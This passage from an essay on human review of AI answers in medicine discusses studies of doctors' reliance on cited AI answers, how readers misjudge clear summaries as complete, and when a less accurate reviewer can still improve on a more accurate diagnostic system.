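Participants trusted the model less with PaperTrail than with ordinary links, but kept about as much of its text. With ordinary links, people who trusted the model more also tended to edit less (a correlation of 0.57), but with PaperTrail this relationship disappeared (0.06).

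Lack of time seems to explain much of this. More than half of the participants mentioned it, and the system took about 90 seconds on average to answer a new question. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". A doctor between appointments has even less time. The researchers also excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished the study, some of them because delays had kept them from using the display properly, which may have removed some of the people the display served worst.

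The reliance score is a poor measure of checking, because someone who corrects the only wrong figure in a draft will score close to 1, while someone who rewrites the draft but keeps the wrong figure may score 0.3. The study shows that a display can make people more sceptical without making them edit more, but it does not show whether they caught more errors.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

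*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to professional review of a searching system. The researchers built CORA, which searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, checks whether it has found enough, and searches up to twice more if it hasn't. It then gives an answer with citations.

Forty-six physicians who work in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone. Then they saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited, marked whether each passage supported it, and gave a final answer. The researchers expected a session to take 20 to 30 minutes, or less than two minutes per question. The physicians did not see the search queries or the passages CORA had rejected.

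Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts also allow a breakdown by whether CORA was right:

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician right before seeing it | Physician right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

When CORA was wrong, the physicians did worse after seeing its answer and sources than they had alone. This doesn't show in the higher average because CORA was usually right.

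Physicians abandoned right answers mostly when a citation seemed to support the wrong one. They kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they thought none of the citations supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when they thought at least one did. A passage could look supportive because it was about the right disease or drug, even though it lacked the fact needed to settle the question.

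They still had good reason to pay attention to the citations. On questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found a supporting citation, and 65.8% of the time when they didn't. Answers that appear supported are therefore more likely to be right, but some are still wrong, including some where review matters most.

The 35% figure is rough, with a plausible range of 17% to 53%. The physicians also rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found the answer convincing and then judged the citations generously. Chanda and colleagues suggest settling this with an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with passages that support them, passages that only match the topic, passages that contradict them, or no passages.

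Other studies report much lower rates of harm, partly because they use a different denominator. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of an image-reading system in which pathologists lost accuracy after AI help in 0.6% of all observations and adopted a wrong AI suggestion in 0.2%. By the first measure, CORA's rate is 3.1% (23 of 736 decisions). But the physicians gave up a right answer in 35% of the cases where CORA could have misled them (17 of 48). A hospital needs a figure like this 35% to know how its doctors behave when the system is wrong.

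*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several randomised trials of doctors working with AI. In one by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In another, it raised their scores on decisions about patient care but made them slower. Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians advice from a deliberately biased AI system. The advice lowered their diagnostic accuracy, even when pictures explained the system's output.

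Google tested review after the fact in the 2025 study *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. Its system interviewed actors playing patients by text, without giving them individual medical advice, then sent a summary with a proposed diagnosis and plan to a primary care doctor. Across 60 scenarios, the final decisions were better than when clinicians did the interviews under the same restrictions. The clinicians were not used to these restrictions, so they probably did worse than they would in normal practice. The result also depends on the quality of the drafts, so it is weak evidence that the doctors would have caught a bad one.

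There is less evidence from finance and law. The financial analysts who tried the checking software FinGround caught some errors it had missed, but the trial doesn't show how many errors the analysts overlooked. Court records contain many false citations that lawyers failed to check, but the records can't show how often lawyers catch false citations when they do check.

### When an explanation is too easy to believe

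These results support the common objection that explanations can make a wrong answer easier to accept by making it easier to follow. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) illustrate this in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, although they were studying something else. They showed each of 100 people recruited online one of four kinds of reasoning and asked them to rate it out of 5. One group read the full reasoning of the model DeepSeek-R1, and another read summaries of it with a 100-word limit.

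Readers rated the summaries 4.54 for having no major gaps or missing steps, compared with 3.33 for the full versions. A short summary of a long text must omit things, so these readers probably mistook clarity for completeness. A doctor could make the same mistake with a clear four-line summary of the dosing run.

Citations can have a similar effect. Chanda and colleagues mention an earlier study in which citations raised people's trust in an answer even when the researchers had chosen the citations at random. But the evidence is mixed. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources that people could check reduced reliance on wrong ones. A source can help a reader catch an error only if it contains enough information to reveal the error and the reader looks closely enough to notice.

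Designers have several ways to respond.

**A display should show conflicts and gaps.** The two creatinine values in the dosing display give the doctor a reason to stop, while a link to last year's result only confirms that the result exists. The analysts in the FinGround trial liked explanations of conflicts best. Chanda and colleagues propose warning the doctor when a search found little, and marking whether a passage proves the answer or is only about the same subject. They also suggest requiring an explicit check before a doctor changes an answer.

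Warnings will stop helping if there are too many. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the software flags all of them along with 5% of the correct ones. Doctors will see 69 warnings, 49 of them false alarms. It would help to warn doctors only when a conflict could change the decision, as the creatinine conflict could. PaperTrail's red cards appeared for any relevant omission, which may be one reason the cards changed people's opinions more than their behaviour.

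**Asking for the expert's judgement first** gives the doctor something to compare the answer with, and lets the hospital count how often doctors abandon a correct view. It does not by itself prevent the problem, since the physicians in the CORA study had all recorded an answer before they saw the system's. In a trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also describes, doctors diagnosed better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave its opinion before or after theirs.

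The system should not see the doctor's view before it answers. According to *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians can push a model towards bad advice as well as good. If the doctor types "full dose?" into the chart and the model then recommends the full dose, their agreement is only weak evidence that the dose is right.

Asking for a full opinion on every case would also take up much of the time the system is supposed to save. For the dosing question, it may be enough to ask the doctor which creatinine value to use.

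Reviewers can be tested with planted errors. Airport security software already adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. A hospital could similarly put old cases with known mistakes into the review queue, clearly separated from live orders, and count how many its doctors catch. If they catch 14 of 20, the estimated catch rate is 70%, with a plausible range of about 48% to 85%.

The planted errors need to resemble the real ones, because a doctor who spots a dose ten times too high may still miss an outdated blood test. The planted errors also need to be rare. People soon learn to expect errors when nine solutions in ten are wrong, as in the maths study, but a doctor who has just approved 50 correct doses in a row may read much less carefully. Staff should know that the tests happen, but not when.

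### When the system is more accurate than its reviewer

All of this assumes that the reviewer would recognise the right answer, which is no longer safe to assume in some medical cases. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* announced results for MAI-DxO, a system that imitates a panel of doctors who propose and challenge diagnoses. In simulated cases, it asks questions and orders tests before settling on a diagnosis.

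박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news report, gives these figures:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians with textbooks and web search | Physicians without references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On a separate set of emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

The physicians were generalists and internists. As the technology site TechCrunch objected, specialists or teams would normally handle cases this hard, so 36% is not a fair estimate of what a good hospital can do. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not show how patients would fare. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

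Still, the person reviewing such a system on a night shift may well be a generalist. If that doctor replaced the system's diagnosis whenever they disagreed with it, the final diagnosis would always be the doctor's own, and accuracy on these cases would fall from 83% to 36%. A doctor who approved every diagnosis would keep accuracy at 83% but catch no errors.

A more selective reviewer can improve on both. Let a be the system's accuracy, d the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer puts right, and f the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils. Then

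final accuracy = a − af + (1 − a)d

and review raises accuracy only if

d / f > a / (1 − a)

When 83% of the AI's answers are right, a reviewer has to correct wrong answers at almost five times the rate at which they make right answers wrong, or accuracy will fall. For example, a reviewer who corrects half of the wrong answers raises accuracy to about 87% if they make 5% of the right answers wrong, but lowers it to about 82% if they make 12% wrong.

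In the CORA study, CORA helped the physicians, but their final accuracy was 82.6%, lower than the 87.5% they would have reached by accepting every answer. They ended up with the right answer in 34% of the cases where CORA was wrong, and with a wrong one in 10% of the cases where it was right, a ratio of about 3. Because CORA was right seven times as often as it was wrong, that ratio had to be at least 7 for the physicians to match its accuracy.

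It doesn't follow that review by a less accurate doctor is useless. Many checks do not require the doctor to be able to make the diagnosis:

- whether the run used the right patient's record and the latest results
- whether the sources contain what the answer takes from them
- whether the patient is pregnant, has an allergy or takes another drug that the answer ignores
- whether a proposed test or treatment would be dangerous if the diagnosis were wrong
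- what the patient has said or wants that is not in the record

A doctor who has never heard of the Cockcroft-Gault formula can still see that a blood test is a year old. The doctor may also know things the system doesn't, such as that the patient has looked much worse since this morning. A simulation doesn't measure the value of this outside knowledge because all its facts come from the case file.

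A doctor can sometimes confirm a diagnosis they would never have thought of. For example, if the system suggests a rare inherited disease, a genetic test may confirm it or rule it out before treatment starts.

Without such a test, the doctor may be unable to tell whether another rare disease fits better, or whether the system stopped investigating too soon. The doctor's disagreement is also weak evidence that the system is wrong. If the doctor is right 36% of the time, the system is right 83% of the time, and the two make mistakes independently, the system will be right in about 90% of the cases where only one of them is. A doctor who disagrees should therefore usually call a specialist or order another test. But if the doctor has found a specific fault, such as an outdated result, the 90% no longer applies, and there is good reason to reject the answer.
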